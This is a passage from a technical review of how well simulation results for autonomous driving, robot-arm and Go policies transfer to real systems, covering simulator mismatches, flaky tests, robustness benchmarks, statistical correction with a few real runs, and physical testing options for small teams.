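Both systems had to stay in the lane and avoid two obstacles. In the easy scenario, the obstacles were on straight sections shortly after turns. In the hard one, the first was on a turn and the second immediately after it. The third scenario took place in a different room with another track, an unfamiliar background and a different floor colour. A run failed if the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

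| System and scenario | Real | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
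| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

In the table, the camera network's five simulated failures in the hard scenario were false alarms. Its success in the simulated new room and the modular system's perfect simulated record in the hard scenario gave false confidence.

Differences between simulated and real images probably explain both of the camera network's mismatches between simulation and reality. In the hard scenario, using a real car and track changed nothing as long as the network received simulated images, but real images with virtual obstacles eliminated every failure. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated obstacle images scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the new room, the simulator made the opposite error and underestimated failures. The room's real background was unlike anything in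 the network's training data, and the team suggests that the simulator's unchanging scenery hid this difference.

The modular system failed for another reason. When the team gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, neither the real car nor the simulated one failed in eight runs. The real failures had therefore come from detecting obstacles with the depth sensor. The simulator's depth readings were too clean to reproduce them.

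The same check shows that an inaccurate vehicle model can be good enough. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's, which was 1.79 metres. But once the planner had exact obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths stayed close. The Fréchet distance between them fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog walk one path and its owner the other without either turning back. The paths probably stayed close because the controller kept correcting the car's course.

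Some other measurements of the car's motion are harder to use. In the reported throttle results, the simulated car travels 30% further than the real one in the same three seconds but at a much lower average speed, which is impossible.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in all six rows. This is less surprising than it looks because only the obstacles were virtual, and the background that caused the camera network to fail in the new room was real. The vehicle-in-the-loop test matched reality less closely than its two failures suggest, because the modular system failed at a different obstacle from the one that caused trouble in reality.

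There were few runs. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 37%, and four in eight with any rate from 16% to 84%. The team also kept running the real car until it succeeded at least four times in each of the first two scenarios, so the exact 50% rate partly reflects when they stopped. The five false alarms in a row against five real successes are much harder to explain by chance.

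The experiment is strong evidence that a simulator can both show failures that don't occur in the real vehicle and miss failures that do, even for one car on one track. It doesn't show how often these errors occur with full-size vehicles or better graphics. The team acknowledges that its simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap, but expects industrial simulators to have similar problems to a different degree.

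### Two simulators, or the same one twice

If a team can't run a physical test, it can at least repeat the simulated test in a second simulator. The results often differ. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one lane-keeping model driving the same road in three simulators. The car reached the end each time, but the run counted as a failure in Donkey and BeamNG and as a success in Udacity.

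*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) also found that results differed between two commercial simulators. It repeated an earlier study of a driver-assistance system in PreScan, which focuses on vehicle physics, and Pro-SiVIC, which focuses on sensors. It recommends scoring tests in ways that depend as little as possible on components that vary between simulators, such as sensors. This would probably make results more consistent, but in the small-car experiment the real failures came from the sensors.

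Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, put such disagreements to use. They pair a simple simulator, which gives the driving software exact positions and moves the car by simplified equations, with a detailed one (CARLA or BeamNG). The simple simulator is 1.8 to 4 times faster. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
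2. Train a classifier to estimate C(s), the probability that the two simulators will agree on a new scenario s.
3. Search for failures, using the simple simulator when C(s) is above a threshold and the detailed one otherwise.

On average, this found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as testing only in that simulator. The gain is useful, but the failures were confirmed only in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that simulators that agree with each other may still differ from a real car, since they can share the same mistakes. Both driving systems that Sorokin and colleagues tested also run on full-size research vehicles, so someone with access could check a sample of the failures on those vehicles.

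The same test can pass on one run and fail on another in a single simulator, even when nothing has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test. The two figures come from different tests, so neither is a general rate.

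*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes of inconsistent test results for a simulated mobile robot, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, variations in how long the network takes to run, and delays in messages between programs. CARLA also does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in the scene (*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, 2025), so two runs with the same settings may contain different traffic.

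Flakiness matters a great deal when researchers compare single runs. Suppose a policy fails a scenario 20% of the time by chance (an invented figure). If a researcher runs it once normally and once with a disturbance that has no effect at all, the two results will differ with probability

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Nearly a third of such comparisons would seem to show that the disturbance had helped or harmed the policy. Repeated runs solve this problem.

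### Fail2Drive's paired routes

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) were concerned that driving models are usually tested in CARLA on the same kinds of scenario they trained on, so a high score could come from memory. Their robustness benchmark, *Fail2Drive*, has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing about it. For example, an animal might replace a pedestrian, or a construction site might lose its warning sign.

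The 17 new scenario types fall into four groups. The first adds a harmless distraction, such as traffic cones in the next lane. The second requires the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and the third requires it to slow down or stop for one. The fourth requires behaviour that is rare in CARLA's standard scenarios, such as waiting because the whole road is blocked.

The team ran each of seven learned driving models three times. It also ran a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator, to check that the new routes were solvable.

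| Model | Success, standard routes | Success, altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

Average success across the seven learned models fell from 63% on standard routes to 48% on altered ones. The models' relative drops averaged 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on the standard routes, but TransFuser++ beat it on the altered ones.

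Individual failures are more informative than the averages. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects instead of camera images, so poor graphics can't confuse it. Its score at construction sites still fell from perfect to zero when researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, not because something was in the way. In another scenario, a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. The scores of the four strongest models fell from nearly perfect to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, has a simulated laser scanner that should register a solid surface.

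Some recorded failures were less serious than others. With stickers or snow on stop signs, the share of scenarios in which SimLingo broke the stopping rule rose from 6% to 33%. The model still recognized the signs but stopped further back from the line, which the CARLA simulator penalized.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to the road. They defend the benchmark by arguing that large-scale tests of dangerous situations on real roads are often infeasible, so researchers need simulated stress tests to compare models at all. They also argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness in the real world.

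The first argument is convincing, since building walls across public roads to test seven research models is impractical. The second argument is too strong as a general rule. The small car's camera network failed every simulated run of the hard scenario but completed every real one, so a policy trained on real images can be robust on a real track without being robust in a simulator. The second argument is more convincing for a policy trained in CARLA, because there is little reason to trust a policy in a less familiar environment if it can't handle a missing traffic cone in the one where it trained.

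Comparing the routes in pairs also cancels any simulator error that affects both equally. But if CARLA renders an animal badly, the model's measured weakness will include the effect of the bad rendering.

### Fooling a detector without changing the drive

An attack's effect on a perception network can disappear in a complete vehicle. The evidence concerns networks that detect objects or signs, not reinforcement learning policies. Typically, stickers or a printed pattern keep a detector from recognizing a stop sign, and researchers often report the share of images in which the attack works.

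A car approaching a stop sign takes many images and may need to recognize the sign in only a few of them. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres a second), with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs

11.1² / (2 × 3) ≈ 21 metres

to stop. An attack that hides the sign at 60 metres but not at 30 may succeed in most images and still leave the car enough room. To cause a violation, the attack has to keep working until the car is too close to stop.

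Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested well-known stop-sign attacks against a complete driving system, and none caused a traffic violation. The attacks' designers had used unrealistic sizes for the sign in the image and had not considered how the car moves and plans. When Wang's team designed an attack that accounted for both, it caused violations, so the failure of the earlier attacks did not prove that the complete system was safe.

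*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition built into commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular cars, but most were much less effective than the original papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attacker has to hide it continuously. Testing a detector alone leaves out this memory, however realistic the image of the sign is.

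### What regulators ask for

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment when a manufacturer uses simulation as evidence. The assessment covers what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what expertise their users need, and whether they suit the system and driving conditions in question.

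United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles take a similar approach. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests.

Research papers usually establish less than this. Of the 235 studies in the mapping, 34 measured a safety outcome and 23 reported no metric. Four in five released no code, data or other material, which makes it hard for others to assess the simulator. Researchers who show that their simulated images look real have addressed only part of the accuracy question, and they may not have considered whether the simulator suits their claim. However, most researchers are not seeking approval for a vehicle, and a paper about rain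 on a laser scanner doesn't need to justify a safety verdict.

A simulator that passes Euro NCAP's checks may still miss failures of perception, because the procedure allows the simulated car to receive perfect information about its surroundings. That is reasonable for checking how a car brakes or steers once it has detected something. But in the small-car experiment, giving the modular system perfect obstacle positions removed all its failures.

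### How much of this concerns deep RL?

Almost none of this evidence concerns reinforcement learning. The mapping study found five studies that used reinforcement learning to transfer a driving policy from simulation to reality, about 2% of the total. It lists them as attempts to reduce the gap between the two, so they may not be tests of robustness. The small-car team tested an imitation-trained network and a modular system, and excluded a small car designed mainly for reinforcement learning as out of scope. Gerstenecker and colleagues cite two driving models trained by reinforcement learning among those whose claims of robustness need checking, but neither is among the seven they tested.

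The lessons about sensors, timing and flaky simulators should also apply to deep RL policies, which depend on the same sensor data and the same vehicle. The camera network's false alarms may not generalize to these policies, though, because the network was trained on real images. A deep RL policy trained in the simulator is more likely to perform better there than in reality, as Raffin and colleagues' walking policy did.

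## How can a small team get evidence about real systems at a cost it can bear?

Few small teams can afford thousands of physical runs, but many can afford fifty and use them to correct the average result of thousands of simulated runs. A team without a suitable robot can run its policy on someone else's, buy a cheap arm or a model car, or study a policy that is normally used in software, such as a Go program. These options differ in which parts of the system are real, and that limits the claims each can support.

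| Route | Main costs | What is real | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs corrected by a few real ones | A robot, a simulator of it, and a few dozen matched runs | The whole system, in the matched runs | Average performance of one policy on that robot |
| Released model on a low-cost arm | A few hundred dollars for the arm, plus equipment for scoring | Camera, motors, delay and contact | Existence of a weakness; failure rates for that arm |
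| Shared robots (RoboArena) | Hosting the policy, and testing other people's in return | Robot arm, rooms and objects | Ranking of finished policies |
| Model car | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Sensors, motor and delay, at small scale | Existence of a weakness in that car |
| Go program | Computing | Everything | Any of the three kinds of claim, about Go programs |

### Correcting a simulator with fifty real runs

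The method needs pairs of runs. The team draws many starting conditions at random, picks 50 of them at random, and runs the policy from each of those both on the robot and in the simulator. It runs the rest only in the simulator. The pairs show how far the simulator is off on average, and the team adds that difference to the large simulated average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

Here Y is a real result, S a simulated one, n the number of pairs and N the number of extra simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) took this approach from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

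Suppose the 50 pairs come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 30 | 5 |
| Real failure | 0 | 15 |

From the 50 starting conditions, the policy succeeds in 70% of runs on the robot and 60% in the simulator. In 10,000 further simulated runs, it succeeds 54% of the time. The corrected estimate is 54 + (70 − 60) = 64%. This is lower than the robot's 70% because the 50 starting conditions were easier than average, at least in the simulator.

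Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a refined version that multiplies every simulated result by a number β, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example β is about 0.75, so the estimate becomes 70 − 0.75 × (60 − 54) = 65.5%. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(Y) / n) · (1 − ρ² · N / (N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results over the pairs. In the example ρ is 0.8, and with ample simulation the last factor is close to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The variance falls to 36% of what the real runs alone would give, as if the team had made 50 / 0.36 ≈ 139 real runs. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 13 percentage points to 8. At a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 0.99 and all that simulation is worth half a real run.

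More simulation can't reduce the variance below this limit, because only real runs can measure the simulator's error. The simpler version, which fixes β at 1, can give a higher variance than the real runs alone. If real and simulated results have equal variance, it reduces the variance only when their correlation ρ is above 0.5.

The correlation in this formula must be measured across runs of a single policy. Most of the high correlations reported for robot simulators compare the average scores of different policies, and ManiGuard's 0.09 for safety violations compares conditions, so neither kind can be used here. A simulator may rank five policies perfectly and still fail to predict which runs of one policy will fail.

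### Savings on real machines

Badithela and colleagues tested two imitation-trained policies on a Franka arm: a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing random noise, and the VLA π0. Luo and colleagues used recorded drives of a real car and a four-legged robot whose policy had learned to walk by deep RL in simulation.

| System | Pairs | Correlation | Gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
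| Diffusion policy, many objects | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| π0, the three easier positions only | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
| Deep RL walking robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

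The arm results are useful but modest. For the diffusion policy, simulation narrowed the confidence interval by 14%, about half of what the variance formula suggests. Badithela and colleagues fixed β at 1 and used intervals that are guaranteed for small samples, both of which reduced precision. Each of the policy's 60 trials averaged five real runs with one object, so the test took 300 real runs. The extra simulated objects came from a public collection, so the guarantee depends on their resembling the real ones.

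The correlation can depend heavily on a single starting position. In the two π0 rows, dropping one difficult position lowered it from 0.59 to about zero. The simulator apparently predicted that this position would be harder than the others, but not how results would vary among the easy ones.

The car result is impressive because a team using only real drives would have needed 807 of them instead of 138. But the simulator had reconstructed those same drives from recordings, and one that generates its own traffic would probably do worse.

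The simulator was almost no help for the walking robot, the case that matters most for deep RL. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. With 50 training pairs, this raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%. They equate the gain to 38% more real tests, which seems to leave out the pairs used to train the network. If those pairs are counted, the 6% drop in variance is equivalent to about 6% more tests. Much of the improvement may also have come from the speed command, since the simulated error alone predicted so little.

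Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say that theirs doesn't cover rare, severe outcomes. If a policy fails in 1% of real runs, 50 real runs will contain no failure about 60% of the time, and the pairs then can't reveal any failures that the simulator misses. To estimate performance under a disturbance, the team also has to apply it in both the real and the simulated run of each pair. Replaying only the worst simulated scenarios on the robot is a good way to confirm that a weakness exists, but those runs aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the average.

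### Betting on the next real run

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, found a way to use simulators without pairs. For each possible success rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against μ before every real run. After a result y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the wealth changes to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ (y − μ))

where λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. The team therefore rules out any μ against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. With a stake of 1 against a rate of 50%, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so eight successes in a row rule that rate out.

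The method uses simulators only to help choose the stake. It keeps several, gives more weight to those that have predicted the real results well, and bets more when their combined prediction is far from μ. A poor simulator leads to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid. The team can also check the results after every run and stop at any time, which would invalidate most ordinary intervals.

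On average, the intervals were 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, or 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real samples. That comparison excludes Badithela and colleagues' method, which needs pairs and so applied to only one of the tasks. The physical tests included a robustness test, in which a swinging pendulum hit a four-legged Unitree Go2 running its manufacturer's controller. The "simulators" in that test were invented probability distributions that contained no information about the robot, so the narrower intervals show that the statistics are efficient but provide little evidence about the value of simulating a robot.

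### Released models and cheap arms

Anyone can download the weights of several VLAs, including versions of π0, and run them without paying for the original training. A team with different cameras or a different arm usually has to record demonstrations and fine-tune the model. Kim and colleagues tested π models in their open simulated benchmark and found them sensitive to the wording of instructions, the arm's starting position and blocked cameras. A team could use these results to decide which disturbances to test in its limited robot time. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares automatic ways to make this choice, with a budget of 100 real runs and variations in camera viewpoint, table height and object position.

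A robot arm for real tests can be cheap. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*) used an SO-ARM101, a small arm with a public design and hobby-grade motors. They trained a policy by imitation to move a bucket to a target 102 mm away, then measured how far from the target the bucket landed in 119 runs. Each run lasted up to a minute, after which they switched the arm off and on and let it cool for at least another minute. At two to three minutes a run, this takes four to six hours. The 119 runs gave the average error to within 13%.

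Scoring was probably the expensive part, because the team measured the bucket's position with five motion-capture cameras that cost far more than such an arm. A simple success test with a webcam would be cheaper but less precise. A cheap arm's own faults, such as loose gears and weak motors, also affect the results, so a failure rate measured on one doesn't carry over to an industrial arm.

For deep RL, suitable hardware is easier to find than a trained policy. For instance, a team that buys one of the low-cost ROBEL robots should expect to train its own policy.

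### Sending a policy to RoboArena

RoboArena lets researchers test a policy on real arms that belong to other people. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set it up at seven universities, all with the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable table with cameras on the wrist and beside the robot. A submission goes through these steps:

1. The submitter runs the policy on their own server. The robot sends it camera images over the internet and receives actions, so the weights stay private.
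2. A program checks the format of the inputs and outputs. A trained operator then tries the policy in a few scenes, ready to stop it if it might damage the robot.
3. An evaluator at one of the universities receives two policies without knowing which they are, arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. A central server turns many such comparisons into a ranking.

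Evaluators earn one comparison for their own policy for each comparison they run, and some institutions sponsor free comparisons for researchers who have no robot. Submitters also have to pay for the server. In the first study, 612 comparisons covered seven policies, and the ranking was already good after about 100.

RoboArena is a convincing way to rank finished policies in ordinary use, but it is less suitable for robustness research. Evaluators choose their own scenes, which provides plenty of natural variety, but Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that changing one condition at a time is hard. For example, a submitter can't request the same scene with the camera moved by five centimetres. Since the policy runs on the submitter's server, the submitter could in principle enter a second copy that adds noise to the images or delays the actions, and compare their scores, but couldn't change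 the physics or the scene this way.

Unsafe behaviour is even harder to study there, because the screening is meant to keep dangerous policies away from the robots and there is no separate score for spills or collisions. If a learned adversary succeeded in making an arm hit the table, it would fail the screening.

All seven policies in RoboArena's first study were VLAs trained by imitation, so the study did not test any deep RL policies. The format could include one if it works from camera images and a written instruction. Tang and colleagues' policy would not fit because it needs the exact position of a peg and its hole.

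### Why a small car isn't a large one

DonkeyCar is a hobby radio-controlled car with a camera and a small computer, and costs a few hundred dollars. F1TENTH cars are one-tenth the size of a real car, usually carry a laser scanner and cost a few thousand dollars. Both can run a deep RL policy, and a crash does little harm. A test on either car includes real sensor noise, motor lag and an actual floor surface, so it gives much better evidence about a physical system than a score in a traffic simulator.

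Scaling still changes the driving problem. A car starts to slide in a bend when v²/r, its speed squared divided by the bend's radius, exceeds what the tyres can hold. Suppose a full-size car takes a bend at 50 km/h. On a track one-tenth the size, with similar grip, a model car comes equally close to sliding at

50 / √10 ≈ 16 km/h

The model then covers a tenth of the distance at about a third of the speed, so everything happens roughly three times as fast. A delay of 0.1 seconds in its computer does as much harm as a delay of 0.32 seconds would in the large car. Slowing the model to 5 km/h corrects this, but the tyres then carry only a tenth of the sideways acceleration and won't slide, so no single speed matches both the delay and the tyre behaviour.

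The camera also sits a few centimetres above the floor, the tyres and suspension differ from a full-size car's, and there are no other drivers. A failure on a model car therefore shows that a policy can fail on a physical vehicle, but a team would need evidence that the same cause would produce the failure at full size before applying the result to a full-size vehicle. That evidence might be easier to get for a policy misled by an unfamiliar background than for one that skids. A model car is also well suited to checking a simulator of that same car, as Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did.

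### Studying a policy where it really works

A small team can also study a policy whose real setting is software. KataGo, a free Go program, was trained by deep RL on games against itself and plays better than any human. Its observations are the exact positions of the stones, and researchers attack the same program that people use, so a win against it is evidence about a real system.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, much as Gleave had done with the simulated wrestlers. An early adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, while the board still held stones that human players would have agreed to remove. So an attack can depend on a detail that users don't care about even when there is no reality gap.

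A later adversary won more than 97% of its games without relying on this. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without help, which is very strong evidence that the weakness is real.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, the second alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, and the third used a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring attack. Gleave's retrained runner also lost to a newly trained adversary, so the pattern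 isn't limited to Go.

The Go results support the claim that a deep RL policy can be extremely strong on average and still lose reliably to a simple strategy. A team that wants to know whether a defence works against an adapting opponent can therefore learn more from KataGo than from a rough driving simulator. But Go has no blurred cameras, late commands or slippery pegs, so a team can't use it to test how a policy handles them or whether a car will stop.

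### A checklist for simulation-only papers

Many teams will still publish results from simulation alone. Winfield's criteria cover the simulator itself, and a reader also needs to know what the authors are using it to claim. Four items would cover most of this:

1. The claim. Say whether it is an existence, ranking or rate claim, and name the class of policies and machines it applies to.
2. The simulated parts. List what the simulator simplifies or leaves out among sensors, delays, controller, contact and other agents. If there is an adversary, give its threat model and say whether anyone could do the same to a physical system.
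3. The check against reality. Report any matched physical runs, counting false alarms and cases of false confidence separately. If the check comes from earlier work, say which robots, tasks and policies it covered. If there was none, say so and limit the claim to simulated policies.
4. The sample size. Give the number of training runs, adversaries, scenarios and repeats of each scenario, with confidence intervals. Physical tests need this too. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), researchers often compare manipulation policies on only 10 to 60 real trials, without reporting whether chance could explain the difference.
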